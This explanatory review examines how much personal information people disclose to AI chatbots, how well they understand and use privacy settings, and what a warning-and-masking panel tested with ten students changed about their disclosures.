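# Do privacy tools change what people disclose to AI chatbots? Evidence on awareness, engagement and protective action

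## What people disclose to chatbots and how a privacy tool could change it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are conversational programs that run on large language models. People use them to draft letters, summarize documents, fix code and ask about symptoms, and a useful answer usually depends on facts the user supplies. Those facts often include personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details that identify someone alone or in combination, such as names, addresses and dates of birth. They may also include details that don't identify anyone but that most people would want to keep private, such as a diagnosis or a debt.

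Researchers have responded with privacy tools. These are anything a user sees and operates to limit the personal information a chatbot receives or keeps, such as a warning in the chat window, a browser extension that blanks out names, or a switch in the settings. How much such a tool could achieve depends on what people disclose without it and what happens to the text afterwards.

### One question, one whole lease

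A tenant who wants to know whether a lease allows parties might paste all nine pages into a chatbot rather than read them to find the one relevant clause. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) wrote a task of this kind for student volunteers, with a follow-up question about maintenance and a second document. The two documents contain 38 mentions of names, 16 phone numbers, 16 street addresses, nine email addresses, four dates of birth and four US Social Security numbers. None of these 87 items is relevant to the party rule, and some belong to a friend or to the owner of the house.

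Real conversations can look much the same. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) read 200 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*. In one, a user pasted an email exchange about poor living conditions and asked what to do next. The emails included the names, email addresses and phone numbers of both the user and the staff member handling the complaint.

Data minimization is the principle of collecting or sharing only the personal data that a purpose requires. Answering the party question requires only one clause, so sharing the Social Security numbers violates this principle. The principle is less helpful when a detail would improve the answer but isn't essential, because someone then has to judge how much the improvement is worth.

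Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity ties privacy to the setting in which people share information. Each setting has norms about what people may reveal and who may pass it on to whom, and sharing that breaks those norms violates privacy. For example, a landlord receives a co-tenant's Social Security number for a known reason. If the other tenant pastes that number into a chatbot, it reaches a new recipient for a new purpose, and the co-tenant has agreed to neither. Software that recognizes only the type of information cannot detect the new recipient, the new purpose or the lack of consent.

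### Where the text can go

Once the tenant presses send, the provider has a copy of the lease, which can leak in a breach if the provider stores it. Zaman and Garimella (2026) note in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* that courts order companies to retain chat logs, that researchers receive them and that companies prepare them for advertising. Staff may also read the logs, which three of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed named as a worry.

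Personal information can also leak through model training. By default, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to train later models, and language models can memorize fragments of their training text and reproduce them. One of the interviewees had typed a classmate's name into GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and it filled in the classmate's school ID. The anecdote shows that such leaks happen, but not how often.

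A chatbot with memory keeps notes about the user within a single account and draws on them in later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined the memory entries in ChatGPT histories that users had donated and found that over 95% were created without a request from the user. The study counted an entry as requested if the message just before it contained a phrase such as "remember this", allowing for typing errors. This test would miss requests in unusual words, but it would have to miss a great many for most entries to have been requested. The study also found that the notes tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

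Finally, users publish conversations by accident. Chatbots offer links for sharing a conversation, and search engines indexed the linked pages from Bard (now Gemini) in 2023, ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* put the number of indexed Claude chats at 200 or more. According to Horne's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that it had given search engines no directory of chats and that users had probably posted the links in public. Conversations without a share link stayed private.

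### How common disclosure is

Share links have also given researchers a large sample of real chats. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, analyzed the users' side of 100,342 conversations that search engines had indexed and web archives had kept. A language model checked each one for 44 kinds of personal data and flagged 8,131, or 8%. The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, which supplied most of the sample, but 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. Of the 9,623 separate issues flagged, 76% were low-risk and 23% were high-risk or critical, a group that includes passwords, financial account details and health records of identifiable people.

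The count has sizeable errors. Three experts checked 200 conversations by hand and judged that 100 of them held private data. The model had flagged 69 of those 100 (a recall of 69%) and 14 of the 100 clean ones, so 83% of its flags were correct (its precision). At that rate of false alarms, it would have flagged at least 14% of the whole collection, which is more than it did. The 200 were therefore presumably harder than average, and the true error rate is unknown. The model also flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, and location is the largest category in the results.

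Sampling matters as much, because these are only conversations that somebody chose to share. Mollaeefar and colleagues call their 8% a lower bound, reasoning that people hold back their most private chats. That is plausible, but 8% could also be an overestimate if people create links mainly for collaborative work that is full of names. The sample contains no unshared chats, so it cannot settle the question.

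Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. In the same collection, Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of conversations, counting diet, exercise and sleep as health. These figures are compatible with the 8% because both studies used broader definitions, and the first counted messages instead of conversations. Job and education account for a quarter of the flagged messages in the first study, and lifestyle and habits for almost a fifth. Personal identifiers and account credentials together make up about 4%, so a privacy tool that looks only for names and numbers would miss most of this information.

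Mollaeefar and colleagues also examined when in a conversation people disclose. Among the 2,036 longest conversations, they found 407 with privacy issues. These contained 1,182 disclosures, 60% of which came in the last quarter of the user's messages. They suggest that users may lose awareness as a conversation goes on, but they did not measure awareness. They concede that the task could explain the pattern equally well, since people often give background early and specifics late. The 407 conversations are also only 0.4% of the whole sample. If the pattern holds more widely, a single warning at the start of a chat would come too early for most disclosures.

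### Privacy against usefulness and convenience

Much of this disclosure is deliberate. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users about their own conversations and concluded that users trade privacy against usefulness and convenience, an account that later work on privacy tools has adopted. Two participants said, "You can't have it both ways." Some accepted the risk, including a woman who gave ChatGPT her detailed work history because resume advice is worth little without it. Others held back. One man wanted financial advice but could not bring himself to state his family's income, and he gave up after getting a generic answer.

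Yet 15 of the 19 had at some point removed or changed personal details in their own messages. One took the personal details out of emails before asking for a revision and put them back afterwards. Another named a different college from the one she had attended. The participants chose which chats to show and could black out parts beforehand, and having done something once doesn't mean they did it regularly. Still, these people already knew how to protect themselves but lacked an easy way to do it, since removing 87 items from a lease by hand, for example, could well take longer than reading the lease.

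A tool can therefore help most with convenience. It can help less with usefulness, because removing a detail the chatbot needs makes the answer worse, whether the user or the tool removes it. Tools can also show people options they have missed. Most of the 19 had never heard that they could opt out of model training, and few people in later surveys used such settings.

### Kinds of privacy tool

Privacy tools act at different times. Several work before a message reaches the chatbot. Rescriber, a browser extension, finds personal details in a draft and offers to replace them or make them vaguer. CLEAR summarizes the relevant privacy policies and describes what could go wrong. Casper automatically replaces personally identifiable information (PII) with labels and warns about sensitive topics. Nezhad and colleagues built a privacy panel in the chat window that lists the sensitive details in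 a message and offers ways to protect them. It is a just-in-time notice, opening when the user presses send. Other tools let users delete a chat, a memory entry or a share link after the conversation. Built-in controls, the settings that the provider supplies, apply across conversations. They let users opt out of training, switch off memory or use a temporary chat.

They differ too in what they do, and the lease shows why that matters.

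| What the tool does | When it usually acts | What happens to the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that a message holds sensitive details | Before sending | Nothing, unless the tenant edits it |
| Explains risks or policies | Before sending | Nothing, unless the tenant edits it |
| Masks details | Before sending | The provider receives it without the masked details |
| Limits later use | In settings or afterwards | The provider receives all of it |

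A masked detail never reaches the provider, so it cannot leak, enter a training set or appear in a search engine. A privacy setting prevents only one of these outcomes. A tenant who opts out of training has still given the provider four Social Security numbers, and deleting a shared chat does not remove the copies that archives have made.

Masking comes in three kinds, which Nezhad and colleagues' panel offers side by side. A placeholder replaces a detail with a type label, so a Social Security number becomes [SSN]. Generalizing keeps a vaguer version, such as the year from a date of birth or the state and ZIP code from an address. Faking substitutes an invented value, such as Arron for Cameron. For the party question, using placeholders throughout would not make the answer worse. If the tenant asked which of two people must pay for a repair, the answer would be unclear if both had the same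 label, so distinct fake names or numbered labels would work better.

### From detection to less disclosure

A warning or masking tool reduces what the tenant discloses only if it detects the sensitive details and the tenant notices the alert, understands the risk, decides that protection is worth the trouble and then acts. The outcome that matters is residual disclosure, the sensitive information that remains after any protective action.

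This process can fail at any step. Detection fails when a tool misses a detail or its designers left it out. Understanding can fail even when people have seen a notice. Horne recalls that some users of Meta's AI app published chats to a public feed after ignoring or misunderstanding a disclaimer. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues thought that ChatGPT used her messages only to judge the quality of its answers, and she could not see how her zip code might appear in an answer to someone else. Someone who does understand the risk may still decide to send the message unchanged.

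A masking tool's protection depends on both how many sensitive details it flags and how many of those the user masks. If a text contains N sensitive details, the tool flags a share r of them (its recall), and the user masks a share m of the flagged details and removes nothing else by hand, N × (1 − r × m) details remain. With 87 details, a recall of 80% and a user who masks half of the flagged items, about 52 remain. This count can understate what is still exposed, because a phone number masked in three places but left in a fourth is still readable.

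A study may test only one link of this chain. Running a detector on a fixed set of prompts measures its recall and precision without involving users. A questionnaire measures what people remember noticing or say they would do, but stated concern predicts disclosure poorly, a gap known as the privacy paradox. Logs of opened panels and accepted suggestions measure engagement, the observable use of a tool, but omit whatever the tool failed to flag. To show that residual disclosure fell, researchers have to count the personal information left in the messages people send with the tool and compare it with the count for the same tasks without the tool.

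## Surveys of chatbot users: high concern and little use of privacy settings

Providers could use their own records to measure how people protect themselves without extra privacy tools, but none seems to have published the share of users who opt out of model training, switch off memory or use temporary chats. The available figures come from surveys and interviews, in which people don't always describe their attitudes and habits accurately.

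### What users report doing

In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and left privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. All but one participant had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a degree. On average, participants reported that they had ever taken 1.4 of the eight protective steps listed.

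| Step | Share who had ever taken it |
|---|---|
| Deleted or cleared chat history | 31% |
| Removed sensitive information from prompts | 27% |
| Learned about the app's privacy from blogs or forums | 26% |
| Read the privacy policy or terms of use | 24% |
| Opted out of model training | 7% |

The remaining steps, which were using a VPN or private browser, exporting chats, and signing up under a false name or anonymous email address, had rates between those for reading the policy and opting out. The table shows whether people had ever taken a step, not whether they do so regularly, so someone who deleted a single chat two years ago counts in the top row. Of the steps in the table, only removing sensitive information from prompts keeps that information from reaching the provider.

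In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) examined how often chatbot users edit sensitive details. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed answers from the 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 763 who used one in their leisure time, 280 said they entered nothing sensitive. Among the other 483, 20% reported always editing sensitive details and 41% never did. People edited more often at work, where 31% of those who entered sensitive material always edited it and 26% never did.

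*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, and about 41% said they were "likely" or "very likely" to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. This is compatible with the 7% who had opted out in the UK, because the US question was about intentions and covered every privacy setting. The US sample is also less representative, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and 61% of participants were between 18 and 34.

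### What people worry about

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), their average was 64 for the statement that they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations and 40 for the statement that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support.

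Tran and colleagues see a gap between concern and behavior here. Since 82% of the sample called chats sensitive and 47% sought health advice, at least 29% must have done both. But someone can seek health advice without revealing anything personal, for example by asking what causes migraines. And people who call information sensitive may mean that the recipient should handle it carefully, as they would expect a doctor to.

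The same survey gives some support to this second reading. Each participant judged 30 scenarios in which a third party received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven features, including the recipient, the purpose and whether someone had removed PII first. Ratings did not detectably differ when the recipient was a hospital rather than an insurance company. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the sharing about 4 points lower when nobody had told them about the data collection and about 2 points lower when the PII had not been removed. Both effects are small compared with the general disapproval, as the average scenario scored only 38.

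Concern also depends on the specific danger. Malki and colleagues presented participants with ten scenarios, and 63% were quite or very concerned about a cyberattack that leaked chat histories, names and email addresses. Participants worried least about a company using chats to train its models, with 74% only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Because opting out addresses only this last scenario, the fact that just 7% did so is weak evidence that people fail to act on their privacy concerns.

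Privacy comes up less often outside surveys. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) collected about 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. A trained classifier flagged 1.2% of them as being about security or privacy. People also post jokes and stories on the forum, so this share doesn't measure how many users worry. In the flagged posts, some users changed their settings and limited what they shared, while others dismissed the risks or thought data sharing was inevitable.

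### What the built-in controls do

Nearly everyone in these surveys used ChatGPT, so its controls are the most relevant. OpenAI trains on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans by default. Users can opt out by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" in the Data controls settings. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on conversations from the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans by default.

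The switch covers less than its position in the menu suggests. It applies to the whole account on web and mobile for signed-in users, but only to the browser where it was set for signed-out users, according to OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ*. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting for material from the user's coding environment. The switch does not affect memories, connected apps, uploaded files or safety checks, according to Notebookcheck's article *ChatGPT*.

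A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history and neither uses nor creates memories, and OpenAI does not use it for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI still receives the text, however, and deletes it after 30 days, according to Pureinfotech's *How to stop ChatGPT from using your personal data for AI training*.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
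|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Training on new conversations | The stored chat, memories, and whatever models have already learned |
| Memory off | Recall of earlier conversations | The stored chat, and training unless the user also opts out |
| Temporary chat | Training, memories and an entry in the history | OpenAI's copy for 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Further access through the user's account | OpenAI's copy, normally for 30 days, and whatever models have already learned |

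OpenAI once combined chat history and training in a single switch, so people who opted out of training also lost their chat history. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reported the change that separated the two settings. Some participants in early interview studies said they didn't opt out partly because they would lose their history, a reason that no longer applies.

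### False beliefs about deletion and opting out

Malki and colleagues tested whether people understood such controls by showing them a settings screen from an invented chatbot and asking what opting out of training would most likely do. 54% correctly answered that the company would not train on their data in future, but the model would keep what it had already learned from it. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had already learned. The remaining 10% expected the company to keep training on their data anyway.

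Many participants made the same mistake about deletion. Forty-three percent expected that if they deleted all their chats, the model would lose what it had learned from them within days, while 47% correctly said that this would never happen. Once a large model is trained, developers have no practical way to remove what it learned from one person. Most participants (88%) also expected the company to erase the chats themselves within days, but OpenAI's standard period is 30 days. The mistake about what the model retains matters more, because people who believe that deletion undoes a disclosure have less reason to hold back.

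People who use ChatGPT at work also know little about how it handles data. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) gave 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT in their jobs eleven true-or-false statements on the subject. On average, participants judged 36% correctly. They report that 90% of participants wrongly believed that OpenAI's privacy policy guarantees that personal information will be anonymized, which the policy mentions only as a possibility. OpenAI does make the weaker promise that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data.

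The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. Participants could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so the 36% reflects uncertainty as well as mistaken beliefs. Some statements also tested the exact wording of the policy, which a sensible user might not know. Employees whose organizations had rules on AI tools scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.15, but still averaged below 40%. The rules may not have caused this difference, since organizations that adopt them may already have better-informed staff.

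Some users also misunderstand how chatbot memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some believed that memory lasts only for one conversation, and others that it adds their chats to the training data. Still others thought, more accurately, that the chatbot saves selected points. One participant was unsure whether the feature existed, and another, an AI researcher, had never used it. Users who think the chatbot forgets everything when a chat ends have no reason to look for a memory setting.

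### Not knowing that a control exists

The most obvious explanation for low use is that people don't know the controls exist, and in two surveys most users did not know that they could opt out of training. When Grosse and Ebert asked weekly users about this in 2024, 77% were not sure whether they could opt out and 14% knew that they could. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 29% said that they had already known about the opt-out. The higher figure may reflect the later publication date, the different sample or the question itself, since respondents can easily claim to have already known about a feature they have just read about.

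In the survey by Malki and colleagues, most participants who knew about the opt-out had not used it. Of the 211 participants, 61 knew about it and 15 had used it. Assuming that all 15 were among the 61, about a quarter of those who knew had opted out and 46 had not. (The paper gives the number who had not as 41 but describes it as three-quarters, which fits 46.) If every participant had known about the opt-out and used it at the same rate, about 25% would have opted out instead of 7%. That estimate is probably too high, since people who already know about a privacy setting are likely to care more about privacy than those who don't.

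About half the participants knew they could delete their chat history, and 66 people (roughly 63% of those who knew) had done so. Informed users were about two and a half times as likely to have deleted chats as to have opted out. People also delete chats to tidy a list or to hide them from someone who shares the device, and they see the result immediately, whereas opting out changes nothing on the screen.

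Reminding people about privacy controls at the right moment might be more effective than telling them once. In the experiment by Nezhad and colleagues, no participants used the built-in controls until a panel displayed two of them, after which five of ten participants used at least one.

### Not believing that a control works

Some people may know about a privacy control but not use it because they doubt it does anything. Responses to the invented settings screen give this explanation little support. Only 21 of the 211 participants expected training to continue after an opt-out, so they could make up at most about a tenth of the 196 who had not opted out. Expecting too much of the control was a more common mistake. However, the screen named no company, so the responses show what participants thought the switch was for, but not much about whether they would trust a particular firm to honor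 it.

Distrust of the companies is easier to find. In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, participants' confidence that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly averaged 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Malki and colleagues invited comments on privacy problems and solutions, and 14 of the 151 people who gave usable answers expressed cynicism or distrust toward providers. Some of these 14 had become more careful about what they typed, while others had given up, including one who noted that their data was already "all over the Internet". Distrust could therefore lead people to disclose less while ignoring the privacy settings.

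The most direct evidence comes from Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They identified nine kinds of control by examining 87 chatbot apps, then surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four controls and rated how having each one would change their willingness to use a new chatbot, how protected they would feel and how well the chatbot would support them. The researchers asked participants to assume that each control was available exactly as described, but they still often doubted that it would work as promised.

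The ability to delete conversations or a whole account raised the ratings most. It raised them more than the training opt-out and local processing (running the chatbot on the user's own device), both of which participants had trouble understanding. Yet local processing is the only one of the nine controls that would keep conversations from reaching the provider. People seem to have preferred the controls that were easiest to picture, even when these protected them less. Because participants rated an imagined chatbot, the ratings show what reassures people but not how much doubt reduces the use of real settings.

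Ignorance therefore explains part of the low use of the training opt-out, and disbelief probably explains less. Neither explains well why 46 people knew about the opt-out but had not used it. They may plausibly have been indifferent to training, since almost three-quarters of the whole sample had little or no concern about it. Malki and colleagues did not report how concerned those 46 people were or why they had not opted out.

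### Choosing from what companies offer

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental and emotional support. All 18 gave interviews, and some also kept a diary for four weeks or joined a focus group. Participants had told chatbots about sensitive subjects such as diagnoses, trauma and money problems. Many carried on despite their worries because therapy was too expensive or friends were unavailable. One participant reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, "let me use it for my advantage". Participants who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful.

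Vecchione and colleagues conclude that people could protect themselves only as far as the options companies provided allowed, however much they knew. Several participants had chosen Claude because of the privacy terms Anthropic stated at the time. Others used temporary chats or a service that required no account. They had no way to check what happened to their conversations afterwards.

The conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because people can always leave out a name or an address, and many in the UK surveys said they did. The conclusion is more convincing for emotional support, because someone who wants help with a traumatic experience has to disclose the sensitive information to describe it. Six of Malki and colleagues' participants had a milder form of this problem when they removed details from their prompts and got less relevant answers.

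*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined another sensitive use, searching for sexual and reproductive health information. Only three participants had used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. Four had used or considered a browser's incognito mode, and five mentioned VPNs. Incognito mode can hide browsing history from other people who use the device, and a VPN can hide an IP address from the provider, but the provider still receives the full question. Participants suggested more detailed opt-outs and a visible notice about data collection before they submit a sensitive question.

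Malki and colleagues heard similar requests. Thirty-seven participants proposed changes to chatbot design, and 21 of them wanted privacy settings that were easier to find and more detailed. Eleven wanted warnings against disclosing sensitive information. Two described a filter that would detect PII in a prompt and either remove it automatically or suggest safer wording.

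## A warning panel in a simulated ChatGPT: ten students with and without it

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a privacy panel that combines the warning and the filter that people in the UK survey asked for. The researchers built the panel and watched ten students use a chatbot without it and then with it. They reported what the students did and why, what they learned, and which parts of the panel confused them.

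### How the panel works

The team built a working copy of ChatGPT's interface as it looked in autumn 2024 and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a student presses send, software in the browser checks the message before it leaves the computer. It looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. If it finds any, it holds the message back and opens the panel to the right of the conversation.

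The panel has a warning at the top that the message may contain sensitive information, followed by a list of the types found. Clicking on a type shows each occurrence, which the student can find in the message, mask or restore to the original. The student can replace any of the six types with a placeholder or fake value, but can generalize only street addresses and dates of birth. An "Anonymize all" button masks every occurrence of one type, but no button masks all types at once. A note under the list warns that it may be incomplete.

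The panel then has two shortcuts to ChatGPT's built-in controls, one for opting out of model training and one for switching off memory. Five frequently asked questions (FAQs) follow. They cover what counts as sensitive, how anonymous chatbot users are, how to balance privacy against usefulness, how today's chatbots differ from older ones that looked up answers in a database, and who is responsible for protecting privacy. The last button sends the message unchanged, and students could press it immediately.

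The team fitted the detector to the study's documents, so it caught every occurrence of the six types. A tool used on unfamiliar text would miss some. The detector also ignored other sensitive details, such as health and financial information, because the researchers wanted to see whether students would protect these without being prompted.

### Two sessions and a hidden purpose

The participants were six undergraduates and four master's students in computer science at a large public university in the northeastern United States. Six of the ten used ChatGPT daily. They took part between March and June 2025, and each received a $70 gift card. They are identified in the papers as P1 to P10.

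Students first answered a survey on what sensitive information is, how important it is to protect it from chatbots, and how a ChatGPT user can do so. At least a week later, each student joined a Zoom session, sharing their screen and thinking aloud while the researcher stayed muted with his camera off. Every student worked without the panel in this session and with it in a second session one to four days later. They answered a survey about the panel within a day and repeated the opening survey at least a week after the second session.

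The researchers did not tell students that the study was about privacy until it was over. The task instructions did not mention privacy and encouraged students to treat the documents as real or as their own. The tasks came in two versions, and half the students started with each.

| Task | Version A | Details of the six types | Version B | Details of the six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify and summarize company emails | 94 | Classify and summarize customer complaints | 34 |
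| 2 | Search a housing contract and a welcome letter | 87 | Search a car lease and a housing contract | 57 |
| 3 | Check a trip for timing conflicts and write an email | 18 | Work out dental costs and write to the dentist | 18 |
| Total | | 199 | | 109 |

These totals count occurrences, so a name that appears ten times counts as ten. Version A has almost twice as many details as version B, mainly because its emails contain many names.

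### Without the panel

In the first session, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy and sent the chatbot most of the sensitive details in their documents. P1 left out some parts she didn't need, such as the "from" and "to" lines of emails, but stopped in later tasks. P8 only asked the chatbot to explain a few terms and did the tasks himself, so he disclosed nothing. None of the ten masked anything or looked for the two built-in controls, which were available through the profile icon, as in the real ChatGPT.

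The students knew they could protect themselves. In the opening survey, all ten wrote that people can leave sensitive information out, and three described masking it. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues interpret the gap between what the students knew and what they did as an example of the privacy paradox. But the Social Security numbers in the contracts were not theirs, so the students had little to lose. The first session therefore probably underestimates how much they protect themselves in their own chats.

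### With the panel

All ten students saw the panel in the second session, and eight used it to mask at least some details.

| Student | Task version | Flagged details masked | Removed details by hand | Opted out of training | Switched off memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | B | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| P2 | A | Some | Yes | No | Yes |
| P3 | B | All | No | No | No |
| P4 | A | Some | No | Yes | Yes |
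| P5 | B | Some | Yes | No | No |
| P6 | A | Some | No | Yes | No |
| P7 | B | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| P8 | A | None | No | No | No |
| P9 | B | Some | No | No | No |
| P10 | A | None | No | No | No |

Of the ten students, three masked everything flagged, five masked some of it and two (P8 and P10) masked nothing. Nezhad and colleagues count only nine students who tried to send sensitive information. They leave out P8 because he barely used the chatbot, although he asked it to classify two emails and sent them with the flagged details intact.

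Four students also deleted some details themselves before sending, usually ones that were easy to spot at the top or bottom of a document. They started doing this only after the panel had appeared at least once in the session, which suggests that it drew their attention to sensitive details in general, as well as giving them a quick way to mask the ones it listed.

The amount of masking also varied with the task version. Everyone who had version B with the panel masked at least some details, and this group included all three students who masked everything. Both students who masked nothing had version A. With so few people, this could be a coincidence. Even if the version made no difference, the three students who masked everything would all have the same version about one time in six. But the content of the tasks could also explain the pattern. Version A involves summarizing email threads,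 which are hard to follow without names, and P10 gave this as her reason for leaving the names in. A study that used only contracts would probably have found more masking than one that used only emails.

Neither paper reports how many sensitive details reached the chatbot in either session. The three students who masked everything flagged disclosed none of the six types in the messages the panel stopped, because the detector caught them all. The five who masked some could have disclosed anything from a few first names to most of a contract. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues write that participants withheld or masked most sensitive information in the second session, but without a count we can't tell how much less they disclosed.

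Students chose how to mask information based on the task. P1 used only placeholders, while the others mixed methods, and most sometimes masked the same type of information differently in different messages. Within a single message, they always masked every instance of a type the same way, although the panel let them choose separately for each one. This made faking less useful, because the panel replaced every name with the same invented name. P9 left the real names in a car lease because the chatbot had to tell him apart from someone else in it, which distinct fake names would have made possible.

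### Details the panel did not flag

Bank account numbers and insurance IDs also appeared in the documents, but the panel was not designed to detect them. Only P1 looked for such unflagged information and removed it. Four other students noticed some of it or said that more sensitive details might be present, but did not try to find or protect them. Two of these four, P2 and P7, praised the note warning that the list might be incomplete.

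The researchers conclude that students relied on the technology to protect them. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that the panel made anyone less careful, because almost nobody had protected these details in the first session either. A more cautious conclusion is that alerting students to one kind of sensitive detail rarely led them to protect another kind in the same document.

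That still limits what such a tool can achieve, because names and numbers are only a small part of what people disclose in real conversations. If users protect only what the tool flags, its designers effectively decide which information gets protected. A general reminder to check the rest does little to change that.

### Reasons for sharing and masking

Students most often considered whether the chatbot needed a detail, and eight of them did so at least once. P6 masked everything flagged in the housing contract because none of it affected the house rules. P7 saw dates of birth on the list, checked the instructions and the car lease to see whether they mattered, and replaced them with placeholders. This is data minimization, and the panel seems to have prompted it by showing her what she was about to send.

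Judging relevance was harder when students couldn't predict how masking would affect the answer. P9 was pleased that placeholders had not made an answer about utilities worse, because he would not have wanted to lose accuracy just to protect his information. Students who never try masking because they expect worse answers won't find out when it does no harm. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could ask for only the material it needs. For example, when P6 said he would paste in emails for classification, the chatbot could have asked for the message text without the senders' details.

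Students also responded to how sensitive the information was, and they reacted most quickly to Social Security numbers. P2 masked them before anything else, and P9 said that he did not want his "going anywhere", although the number belonged to a fictional version of himself. Opinions about other details varied. P1 did not consider a street address much of a privacy concern, and P7 was surprised that the panel flagged addresses and dates of birth as sensitive but accepted the classification. A flag can therefore change what people regard as sensitive, and whether that helps depends on how well the designers chose what to flag.

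Four students considered whose information it was but drew different conclusions. P2 protected her own contact details more carefully than other people's, and added that this was "not good". P4 sent his own details in the same task because they were only his. P5 considered whether a company would want its customers' complaints shared. In contextual integrity terms, P4's rule is easier to defend, since he can consent to sharing his own phone number but not his landlord's. The panel's list doesn't show whose details it has found, so it doesn't help users make this distinction.

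Effort influenced three students' decisions. P5 said he wouldn't normally mask anything, but clicking a button was easy. P1 had no objection to sharing names but masked them anyway because it took so little work. P9 pointed out that faking created extra work, because he would have to change the invented names in the chatbot's answer back to the real ones.

Some students also shared details because they underestimated the risk. P2 thought one type of information could not reveal much about a person. P5 copied an insurance document starting just below his name and thought that was enough to protect him. They were right that combinations of details are more revealing, but a single phone number or Social Security number can identify someone, and an insurance document without a name may still contain a date of birth and a member number.

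P1 and P2 also saw little harm in sharing information that was already public. P1 applied this reasoning to a travel itinerary, since anyone can look up the venues. But the itinerary also reveals when a particular person will be at them, which isn't public. The panel could not correct this mistake because it checks each detail separately, and the risk comes from the combination.

### Replacing one protection with another

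Eight students explored the built-in controls once the panel displayed them, and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two switched off memory; P4 did both. Two students treated using one kind of protection as a reason not to use another.

P4 masked some details at first. He stopped after opting out of training and switching off memory, reasoning that OpenAI had promised not to train on his messages and would lose a lot of money if it did. The opt-out does prevent training, except that OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Masking would also have kept the details out of OpenAI's stored copy.

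P9, by contrast, left training switched on because he had already masked most of the important information. Masking was safer because OpenAI can't train on a Social Security number it never received. But he had masked only some of the flagged details, so the rest of what he sent remained available for training.

When P4 noticed that faking gave everyone in the emails the same name, he sent the real names and told the chatbot to replace them to protect people's identities. This kept the names out of the chatbot's answer but offered little protection, because OpenAI had already received them.

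Earlier experiments suggest that P4's behavior may not be unusual. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 134 university students ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing and drug use. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. The other groups gave permission separately by ticking a box, so they could answer without allowing publication. Students who had this choice let the researchers publish more answers, especially to intrusive questions. In one group, every student also let the researchers publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them easier to identify.

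Brandimarte and colleagues call this the control paradox. People who feel in control of releasing information may pay less attention to what others could do with it, and end up more exposed. P4 fits this pattern only partly. His opt-out removed a real risk, so it made some sense for him to relax, while the students in Brandimarte's research gained no protection after publication. But he went too far in treating the opt-out as a replacement for masking. We can't tell from one student how often this happens, and the study had no group that saw the masking tools without the built-in controls.

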